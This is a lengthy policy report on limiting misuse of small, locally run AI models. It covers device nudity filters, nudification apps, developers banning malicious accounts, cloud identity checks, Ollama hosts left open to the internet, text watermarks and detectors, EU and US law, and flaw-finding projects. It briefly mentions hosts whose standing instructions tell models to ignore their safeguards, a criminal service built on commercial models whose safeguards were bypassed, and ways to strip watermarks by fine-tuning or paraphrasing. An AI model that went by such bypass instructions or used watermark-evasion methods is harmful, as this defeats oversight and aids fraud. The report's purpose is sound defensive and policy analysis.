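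Software with access to the camera and screen can also create new security holes. According to Cowburn, the HMD Fuse went off sale after researchers found serious flaws in its safety system. One researcher said that some of the flaws could reveal a child's location and let someone disable the protections, although TechRadar had described the phone's HarmBlock software as impossible to switch off or work around. Other products may be safer, but a block on every phone in the country would be a much more attractive target than one on a specialist handset.

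Wrong decisions would matter even without reports. Cowburn lists medical photos, breastfeeding advice, sex education and news photographs as examples of harmless or important nudity that a phone might block. Someone could also design innocent pictures to trigger the classifier, much as the researcher did with NeuralHash.

### Nudification apps in the official stores

Apple and Google can also protect phone users by keeping harmful apps out of their stores. Both companies' rules prohibit apps that undress people in photos, but audits in 2026 found many such apps on sale.

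In January, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 64 apps that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. After they and the broadcaster CNBC contacted the companies, Google removed 31 apps and Apple removed 27 or 28.

The group tested the stores again in the spring by searching for terms such as "nudify" and "face swap". Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 apps in Apple's top results could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. The stores also showed ads for such apps, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors to use them. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google another seven.

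These rates apply to searches for suspicious terms, not to photo apps in general. The apps had 483 million downloads in total, but many also offer ordinary editing, so that figure doesn't show how many people used them to undress someone.

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and could make fake nudes with 109 of them, or 70%, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not all.

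Store reviewers have a difficult job because developers often advertise these apps as tools for jokes or trying on clothes. An app that puts one face onto another body will also put it onto a naked body unless the developer adds a check. Removing an app from the store can persuade its developer to add one, and several developers tightened their filters after the audits. When testers retried two apps that had produced nudes in the January audit, they got only bikini pictures.

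Some of the apps use a remote model instead of running a small one on the phone. At least one sent its requests to xAI, whose Grok model produced the images. A store can remove such an app, and the company supplying the model can cut off its access. An app that contains its own model has no supplier that can cut it off, and copies already on people's phones may keep working after the store removes it. The UK has also made supplying nudification tools a crime, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026) notes.

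### Where the checks help

Blocking nude images on a child's phone would help most when someone is pressuring the child to take one. The National Crime Agency supports the UK plan because offenders use such images for blackmail, and the abuse often escalates quickly once an image exists. A block on the camera could prevent the first image. It would work however the offender wrote the messages, so it offers some protection against a person who uses a small model to groom many children at once. The block is one of six changes the agency wants, alongside limits on strangers' ability to find and contact children.

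The problem is large, although Nandy overstated one figure when she told Parliament that children had produced 91% of child-abuse images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's 91% figure is the share of reports in 2024 that contained any self-generated material. In 2025, the share was 85%, or 266,397 of 311,610 reports, according to Digital Watch's *UK's IWF backs on-device nudity detection to protect children online*.

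A block would also stop a pupil from using a phone to view or share a fake nude of a classmate. This should include images from apps installed outside the official stores, as long as the check covers the whole screen. Store rules can't block these images, because Android users can install apps directly from a website.

The same pupil could run an image model on a computer, which the UK plan doesn't cover. Adults who have proved their age can remove the block from their own phones. Sir Julian Lewis, a member of Parliament, asked what would prevent a parent from letting a child use a phone under the parent's identity (Lewis (2026), in *DCMS*). A blackmailer can take an ordinary photo of a child from social media and turn it into a fake nude on a computer. The child's phone might block the picture, but the blackmailer could still send it to the child's relatives.

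Fraudulent text is even harder to catch this way, because a classifier can check only the words, and a fraudster's e-mail about an invoice may be identical to a real supplier's. Blocking every such e-mail would also block ordinary business, and fraudsters can write theirs on a computer without a classifier.

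## Monitoring who uses AI and for what

Monitoring patterns of use can expose fraud that is not visible in a single request. A fraudulent e-mail can look exactly like an honest one, but asking for thousands of them under dozens of false names is suspicious. Someone must be able to see this pattern, and whether anyone can depends on where the model runs.

If a fraudster uses ChatGPT or Claude to write a batch of e-mails that pose as a bank, the request goes to the company that made the model, which can link it to an account and to everything else requested from that account. If the fraudster rents a server and runs an open-weight model on it, the hosting company knows who pays and how heavily the server is used, but usually not what the model writes. If the model runs on the fraudster's own computer, nobody else sees anything until the e-mails arrive.

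| Where the model runs | Who can identify the user | Who can read the requests | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A host that offers an open model as a service | The host | The host, if it checks or keeps them | The host |
| A rented server that the customer controls | The host | Usually nobody | The host, if it learns of the misuse |
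| The user's own computer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### What developers find in their logs

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators start from automated detection tools, tips and public sources. They work out what an account was doing and who was behind it, then ban the account.

The logs can reveal a lot about how people misuse a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. They had it write daily reports giving each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. Some asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI judged that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month,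 but could not check the scammers' own figures.

Developers have closed many such accounts. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more in that period but analysed only cases with enough detail to study. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the 832 had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) records that the company disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Google (2026) has also disabled accounts linked to misuse.

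A developer can sometimes act against an online campaign before it reaches many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Social media companies usually notice such a campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic could see the agency using Claude to write the articles. It removed the agency's account before the sites had built a real audience.

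The harm that the bans prevent is hard to measure. Nobody knows how many misusers the developers miss, and the developers choose which cases to publish. Many of the influence campaigns might also have failed without a ban. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI rated their activity at the lowest of six levels of reach because most posts drew little or no response.

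AI companies sometimes ban users only after the damage is done. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and their software suppliers. The attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 GB of data, including records of party donors and members. For a month, the attacker used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Logs show which account made a request, but someone other than the account's owner may have made it.

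These cases involve models far too large for a home computer, but the writing would not need a model that large. At 1,000 tokens each, the 8,913 fake news articles come to about 9 million tokens. A gaming card running a 30-billion-parameter model at 120 tokens a second could write them in about 21 hours, although a small model might do badly in some of the 20 languages. The hacking campaigns would be much harder to carry out with a small model, because they relied on AI agents that broke into systems and sorted stolen data for hours at a time.

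### Whether banned users turn to local models

If people banned from ChatGPT or Claude install an open model instead, the ban delays them by little more than an afternoon. The closest thing to a documented case of this comes from China. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

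This shows that a refusal did not stop the campaign, but it does not show that a local model replaced ChatGPT. According to the user's reports, the campaign had hundreds of human operators, who could have written the posts themselves. The user also reported that teams in one province had experimented with two open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which OpenAI could not confirm. Qwen2.5 comes in sizes that fit on a gaming card, but the full DeepSeek-R1 does not fit on one. The user was still working with ChatGPT, so the teams appear to have used local models alongside it. OpenAI later banned the account.

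Other evidence suggests that many misusers prefer the leading commercial models. Both groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT through connections that hid their location, even though capable Chinese models were freely available to them. OpenAI says it can't tell why. OpenAI also describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT after being banned. According to Google, Xanthorox, a service sold in criminal marketplaces as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. Criminals also steal access to Claude, which would make little sense if free models worked just as well for them.

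All of this evidence comes from companies that can see only the people still using their services. Someone who gave up ChatGPT for a local model in 2025 and never returned would not appear in any of these reports. The evidence therefore shows that some misusers stay with commercial models or return to them, but not how many leave. Seized computers and court cases would be better evidence because they could show what a banned user did next.

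Whether banned users switch to small models probably also depends on the task. Someone who writes short persuasive messages loses much less capability by switching than a hacker does, and so is more likely to switch after a ban.

### Open models on rented servers

Many people run open models on rented computers because they lack a suitable graphics card or want a larger model. How much the host can see depends on the service it sells.

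Some hosts run the model themselves and answer requests through a programming interface, so they receive every prompt, much as the developer of a closed model does. In June 2025, Google identified malware that a Russian state-backed group was using to steal documents. The malware ran on a victim's machine and sent requests through Hugging Face to a language model, which returned the commands it needed. Hugging Face could in principle have recognised and blocked those requests.

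Other hosts rent out a bare machine, and the customer installs whatever they like. The host has billing details and can measure processor load and network traffic. It normally doesn't read the machine's memory, and a hospital or a bank would not rent from a host that did. A language model writing scam messages creates the same kind of load as one answering customers' questions, so the host will usually learn about the misuse only from a complaint. It can then switch off the machine and tell the police who paid for it.

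### Identity checks on cloud customers

That information is useful only if the customer gave a real name. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, like those banks already follow, cloud companies would have to establish who their customers are. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept an account. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

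President Trump later revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, Biden's order on AI. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

The government has since added customer checks to its export controls on advanced chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy for some chip exports. Exporters must now give the bureau lists of intended remote users with ties to eight places, including China and Russia, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

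The November 2026 rule on remote access goes further, but only for very large customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is calculated as

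total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

A disinformation campaign needs only a tiny fraction of that. Puri's largest simulated botnet takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 25 minutes. Even at a tenth of that speed, the job would take about four hours and cost around $8 if the chip rents for roughly $2 an hour. A reporting threshold low enough to include it would also include nearly everyone who rents a chip for an afternoon, and the amount of computing alone would not show which of them was running a botnet.

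The identity checks in the 2024 proposal did not have this weakness, because they applied to accounts of any size. They would have helped investigators who had already found a suspicious server learn who rented it. However, they covered only foreign customers, so an American fraudster renting a server would have been exempt. Criminals can also obtain verified identities. One group in Anthropic's report stockpiled verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and captured identity documents from its victims. Identity checks also don't cover models running on someone's own computer.

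### Self-hosted models left open to the internet

Some self-hosted models are visible from outside because their owners have left them open to the internet. In January 2026, two security organisations published a survey of computers running Ollama, a popular free program that lets people use open-weight models on their own computers. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can open it to others, deliberately or by mistake. The survey scanned the internet for machines that responded as Ollama does and recorded which models each one offered.

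SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, written with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports a total of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, but far fewer were open at any one time. More than a third of the hosts appeared in only one observation, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three-quarters of all observations. An earlier one-day count in Censys' *Ollama Drama*, from about September 2025, was 21,100. If the scanners identified hosts by internet address, they may also have counted some home computers several times, because home connections often change address.

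Most of the models were small. The most common size, found on 26% of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of all the copies the survey recorded used 4-bit formats. These sizes and formats suit gaming graphics cards. Nearly half the hosts offered models that could also use tools, for example to run code or contact other programs.

An open host lets strangers use the model without an account. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these hosts to write spam or phishing e-mails while the owners pay for the electricity. The risk is more serious when the model can use tools, because an outsider might be able to reach an organisation's internal files through it. The survey measured the opportunity for such misuse, but did not count how many strangers had taken advantage of it.

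The survey found clear signs of deliberately unrestricted use on at least 201 hosts, or about one in 870. These hosts had standing instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the scan could detect only instructions that a host disclosed and that used standard wording. The survey also reveals little about the many people whose local models are not accessible from the internet, which is Ollama's default setting.

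Holding anyone responsible would be hard. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of the hosts could not be assigned to a type of network or operator. A large cloud company can shut down a customer's exposed server, but no company can do that to a computer in someone's home.

### Signals that remain when a model runs offline

A hosting site's download records show that an account or an internet address fetched a particular file. These records could help police who already have a suspect, especially if the file was a tool with an obvious harmful purpose. They are nearly useless for finding suspects, because GLM-5.3 alone had about 410,000 downloads in a month and the records don't show what people did after downloading it. People also pass on copies that the original site never records.

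Companies can see much more on computers they own. Security software can list the programs on an employee's laptop, find large model files and detect when a model contacts other systems. Employers have good reason to look, since an employee may have installed a model without permission or accidentally opened it to the internet. SentinelLABS recommends that organisations protect and monitor models with the same controls as any other system reachable from outside. This would reduce the number of exposed hosts and might catch a dishonest employee, but no employer monitors the computer of a fraudster working at home.

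The most useful signals come from the platforms where AI output is posted or sent. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, but its operators reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. Those companies could act on how the accounts behaved, regardless of which model or person had written the posts. Reports from such companies also help AI developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into Cambodian scammers that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

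Incident reports from victims can reveal attacks that no AI company saw. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines data from Google's Gemini models with findings from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients. An investigator working for a victim may find malware that calls a language model, or a model running on a compromised server. But a scam e-mail carries no record of the model that wrote it.

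Laws on incident reporting mostly apply to developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of upper-tier models to report serious incidents, but few small models reach that tier. The developer of a downloaded model also can't learn about an incident unless someone reports it. Reports from banks, police and hospitals would cover small models better, because these organisations deal with the victims whatever the attacker used. Such reports would show which harms are growing, even when nobody can identify the model.

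### Inspecting private computers

A government could close the gap by requiring every computer to run software that looks for AI models and checks how people use them. Finding a model would be fairly easy but almost useless, since owning one is legal and common. To learn what someone was using it for, the software would have to read their prompts, and many people run models locally to keep their prompts private. The software would also produce the kind of false alarms that overwhelm on-device scanning for rare content, and what it was looking for would be less clearly defined.

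At the rate measured in the Ollama survey, an inspector would have to examine roughly 870 exposed computers to find one with instructions to ignore safeguards. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, 86 of every 87 owners would lose their privacy for nothing. The remaining owner might be a novelist or security researcher with a legitimate reason for the instructions. People committing fraud would have the strongest reasons not to cooperate with the inspection.

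Monitoring by a developer also reduces privacy somewhat, as the detail in OpenAI's reports shows. But customers send their requests to the company and can choose another service, and the company can investigate a few suspicious accounts without searching anyone's computer. The company also learns much more, because its logs contain the requests themselves.

Searching one suspect's computer under a warrant is easier to justify than inspecting everyone's. Police start with a victim, a payment or a fake account and trace it to a person, so most people who use local models are never investigated. A seized laptop may still hold the model and a history of what its owner asked. If police routinely recorded which model they found and whether a commercial provider had banned the owner, they would produce the missing evidence on how often banned users turn to local models.

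## Watermarks and detection of AI-made content

An e-mail written by a language model normally carries no trace of the model. A watermark adds a statistical signal that readers don't notice but a detector can find. If scam messages reliably contained such a signal, a mail provider could flag them no matter where the model had run. But whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to add the signal.

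### A hidden pattern in the choice of words

Many text watermarks build on the method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Before the scores become probabilities, the watermarking program uses the previous token and a secret rule to split the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then adds a small bonus to the scores of the favoured ones. The split changes with the previous token, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

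The bonus has little effect where only one token makes sense. After "Barack", the model will nearly always write "Obama", whichever group that token is in. The bonus often determines the model's choice where several words would work equally well.

Anyone who knows the rule can repeat the splits and count the favoured tokens, without access to the model. They then calculate

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

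Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of favoured tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the rule favours at each step. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about γT favoured tokens by chance, and z measures how many standard deviations g is above that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000.

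The table shows z for texts of different lengths, assuming the rule favours half the vocabulary and 70% of each text's tokens are favoured.

| Tokens in the text | Favoured tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 350 | 8.9 |

The signal in the 200-token text is clear. About one in 27 human-written texts would match the 20-token result, so that result is useless as evidence. Short scam messages are therefore hard to watermark. The largest botnet in Puri's simulation writes posts of 100 tokens, which only just reach the threshold. A social media company could pool five posts from one account for a much clearer result, but only if the posts differ. The detector should count a repeated phrase once, because the watermarking rule treats it the same way every time.

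A larger bonus for favoured tokens makes the signal stronger. In an experiment with OPT-1.3B, a very small model, texts of 200 tokens contained an average of 159.5 favoured tokens, and the detector identified 98.4% of the texts. Most of the ones it missed were highly predictable, such as passages the model had memorised. Removing the watermark from a long text by hand requires changing roughly a quarter of its tokens.

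### The watermark in Claude

Text watermarks came into wide commercial use in 2026. Anthropic says that Claude models released after 2 August carry a version of SynthID-Text, a Google method that chooses between candidate tokens in a secret tournament. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the watermark indicates how likely Claude is to have been involved in a text, but does not identify the user or the conversation. Critics argued that influencing word choice must make a model's writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

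Outsiders can hardly tell whether a model uses such a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect one in Claude's output without the secret key, by testing whether particular strings of digits consistently pushed the model towards one of four words. A published test found nothing in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a clear effect in Claude Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

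Anthropic later listed the two comparison models as watermarked, and one of them then showed an effect of the same size without refusing anything. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, although a version of Qwen3-8B without a watermark produced an equally large effect in a similar test. A regulator who wants to verify a company's watermark will probably need the company's key or detector.

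### Images, sound and signed records

An image watermark makes tiny changes to pixels across the whole picture, in a pattern that a detector recognises. An audio watermark does the same to a recording, with changes too faint to hear. A photo or a minute of speech has far more room for a signal than a short text does. Google puts SynthID watermarks into images, audio and video from its own models.

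A provenance record is a signed statement of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. The main standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies. The software or camera that makes the file signs the record with a secret key, so a file changed afterward no longer matches the signature. OpenAI and Google attach these records to AI images, and some cameras attach them to photographs. But the record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites delete attached data from uploaded pictures.

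Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) agree to use both a watermark and a record for images, audio and video, because a watermark stays in the content and a record can hold more detail. They need only watermark plain text, since it can't carry a record.

Signed records are also less trustworthy when they come from a model on someone's own computer. The program needs the secret key to sign records, and the computer's owner may be able to extract the key and use it to sign false ones. The Code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys in local programs.

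### Watermarks in open-weight models

The usual text watermark is added by a separate program that runs alongside the model, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, an image model, likewise came with software that added an invisible watermark, and users could turn it off.

Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark into the weights. In *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), the developer changes only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The changed layer adds the bonus to the favoured tokens by itself. It chooses those tokens according to the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase should tend to keep the same ones. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original model, which the developer keeps secret.

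Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp and three earlier methods on models with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The table shows the share of texts from watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B that each method detected, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. The last two columns show results after the researchers fine-tuned the models on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, without trying to remove the watermark.

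| Method | After paraphrasing | After fine-tuning, news text | After fine-tuning, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 90.7% | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 72.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| GaussMark | 55.0% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| KGW Distilled | 60.2% | 95.2% | 9.0% |

The last column is the most relevant to fraud, because someone who wants a scam message will usually ask the model for one. In that column, the best methods missed about three in ten texts after routine fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 60 million tokens of web text to erase the watermark, detection also fell for all four methods, though OpenStamp held up best.

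Quantization is much less of a problem. OpenStamp's detection rate on news text stayed at 100% after compression to 4 bits, and the other methods lost little or nothing. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) had already found that watermarks survive quantization and pruning (removing some of a model's weights) because both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. But it concluded that the watermarks then available were not durable overall. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, can also weaken watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive it.

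OpenStamp can't protect models whose original weights are already public, including every small open model people use today. Its detector also has to run the text through the models, which takes more computation than counting tokens, and no single false-alarm rate holds for every kind of text. Even a perfect watermark of this sort would affect only people who chose a marked model over an unmarked one.

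### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for traces that AI models leave unintentionally, such as unusually predictable wording or faint regularities in an image. Only these detectors could recognise unmarked output from a small model. They are trained on examples, and do worse on output from generators not represented in those examples.

Detectors of AI-made content can be inaccurate. In OpenAI's own tests in 2023, its early text detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. Detectors for images, audio and video have a similar problem. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected fakes that were circulating online in 2024 and found that open-source detectors did far worse on them than on older test sets. Detectors have improved since 2023, but so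 have generators. The EU's Code, published in June 2026, still treats this kind of detection as optional because it was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal standard.

The main harm from AI detectors is false accusations. If a university checks 10,000 honest essays with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, it will accuse about 100 innocent students, who may be unable to prove they wrote their work. The errors can also fall mostly on one group. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people learning English (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

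A watermark detector set at z = 4 would produce less than one false alarm in 10,000 essays, but a correct detection can still mislead. Stan (2026) reports in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark also appears in text that the model only proofread. A student who wrote an essay alone and asked Claude to correct the spelling could therefore appear to have cheated.

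### What the law requires of small open models

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers of AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, must mark the systems' output, even if the software is free and open-source. Someone who publishes only a model does not have this duty. The guidelines, which are not binding, encourage model developers to build in marks where feasible, but a developer can still put a small model's weights online without any watermark.

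According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code went further and suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights during training. The final Code encourages watermarking at the model level but does not require it. For open-source releases, it is enough to advise users in the documentation against removing attached records.

The duty falls instead on a company that builds a product from the model. It can rely on marks the model's developer added but remains responsible for them, as the law firm William Fry explains. Captions and other short outputs are exempt. The Code sets the limit for plain text at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so many phishing e-mails and almost every social media post are exempt.

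Users have separate duties to label deepfakes and some published text as AI-made. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, even if they post deepfakes on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from fraud would not qualify for that exemption and, in principle, would have to label their deepfakes.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code that covers marking, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which all publish open-weight models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to follow the Act.

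Among US states, California has gone furthest towards covering open models. Its AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, requires providers with over a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It does not require marks in text. The amendment also bars sites where people download models from knowingly offering a generative system that fails to add the disclosures, starting in January 2027. This could put pressure on hosts of small image models, although a user could still disable the marking after downloading a model.

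### Why mark honest content

Marking AI-made content can be useful even if criminals don't cooperate, because many people who misuse AI still do so through commercial services. If the articles that Claude wrote for the French advertising agency's fake news sites had carried a watermark, most would probably have been long enough for it to be detected. A social media company could then have linked the sites to the same AI provider, though the watermark would not have identified the agency.

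Signed records can also protect genuine content. If a news agency signs its photographs, an editor can confirm that a picture came from the agency and that nobody has altered it since. This works equally well against fakes from a small model, because the editor checks the real photograph. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention that developers can also use watermarks to keep AI-written text out of the training data for new models.

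People may start to treat unmarked content as human-made. Ashley Casovan, of the privacy association IAPP, told Politico that the new rules move people from judging for themselves whether something is AI-generated to looking for a verified symbol, as Uuk reports. Someone who relies on the symbol may be easier to fool with a small model that leaves no mark. A detector that finds no watermark should therefore report only that it found none, because the text could have come from a person, an older model or an unmarked small model.

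## Strengthening the targets of attack

Strengthening the targets of attack works whichever model the attacker used. Someone can run a small model without leaving a record and remove every identifying mark from its output, but a fraudster still has to move money out of a bank account, a hacker still needs a flaw in a real server, and someone planning a biological attack still needs physical material.

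Some writers conclude that governments should put most of their effort into strengthening the targets of attack. A Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* predicts that AI security will look more like fraud prevention than arms control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious, arguing that such measures should complement restrictions on models, which become harder to enforce as more people can build or modify models.

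### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Societal adaptation means acting on the last three steps while taking the capability and its spread as given.

In their example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing e-mails to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping employees' contact details private (avoidance). It can make the e-mails less likely to succeed by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence). It can also store false documents among the real ones, so a thief cannot rely on what they steal (remedy).

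The table applies the same division to the harms that small models might make worse.

| Harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Prosecute attackers | Find and fix flaws | Backups and spare systems |
| Biological misuse | Screen DNA orders | Vaccines and protective equipment | Treatment |
| Fraud and voice cloning | Close criminals' bank accounts | Call-backs and payment delays | Freeze and refund the money |
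| Disinformation | Make fake accounts harder to open | Media literacy | Corrections |
| Sexual deepfakes | Criminal penalties | Block uploads of known images | Fast removal |

This is a way of generating ideas, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well their examples work. They also warn that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

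With AI, defenders have only the adaptation window. Heim and Pilz call this the "critical period", in which the large developer that first meets a dangerous capability should warn governments and use its stronger model to build defences. For a flaw in software, the defence succeeds if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < adaptation window

Defenders may have less time to prepare for AI-assisted hacking, at least from large open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent large open models 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

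### Finding flaws before attackers do

The largest attempt to use this window began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because nobody had strong enough safeguards for such a model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker Claude model in an earlier version.

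The partners had a head start. GLM-5.3 was probably the first open-weight model with hacking ability roughly similar to Mythos Preview's, and its weights became public just under five months after the project began. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored about three percentage points lower on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview did in CAISI's tests, although the two testers may have used different settings. GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, so defenders should have longer before a small model reaches that level.

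Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed, but it has published figures for a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. In May, Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the totals for reported and fixed flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures again about five months into the project.

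| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | About five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Fixed, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |
| Fixed, according to Anthropic's public ledger | – | 202 |

Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, emphasises that only 0.8% of the findings had been fixed, but those findings include thousands that no human had yet checked. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, 8% had been fixed according to the ledger and about 17% according to the dashboard, and nobody outside the company can explain the difference. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing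 details.

The dashboard's count of fixes rose by 324 in about 15 weeks, or roughly 22 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need over a year and a half to deal with the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic reported no more. That is longer than the year or so it usually takes for a new AI ability to reach models that run on a gaming graphics card. The pace may improve, and the dashboard misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

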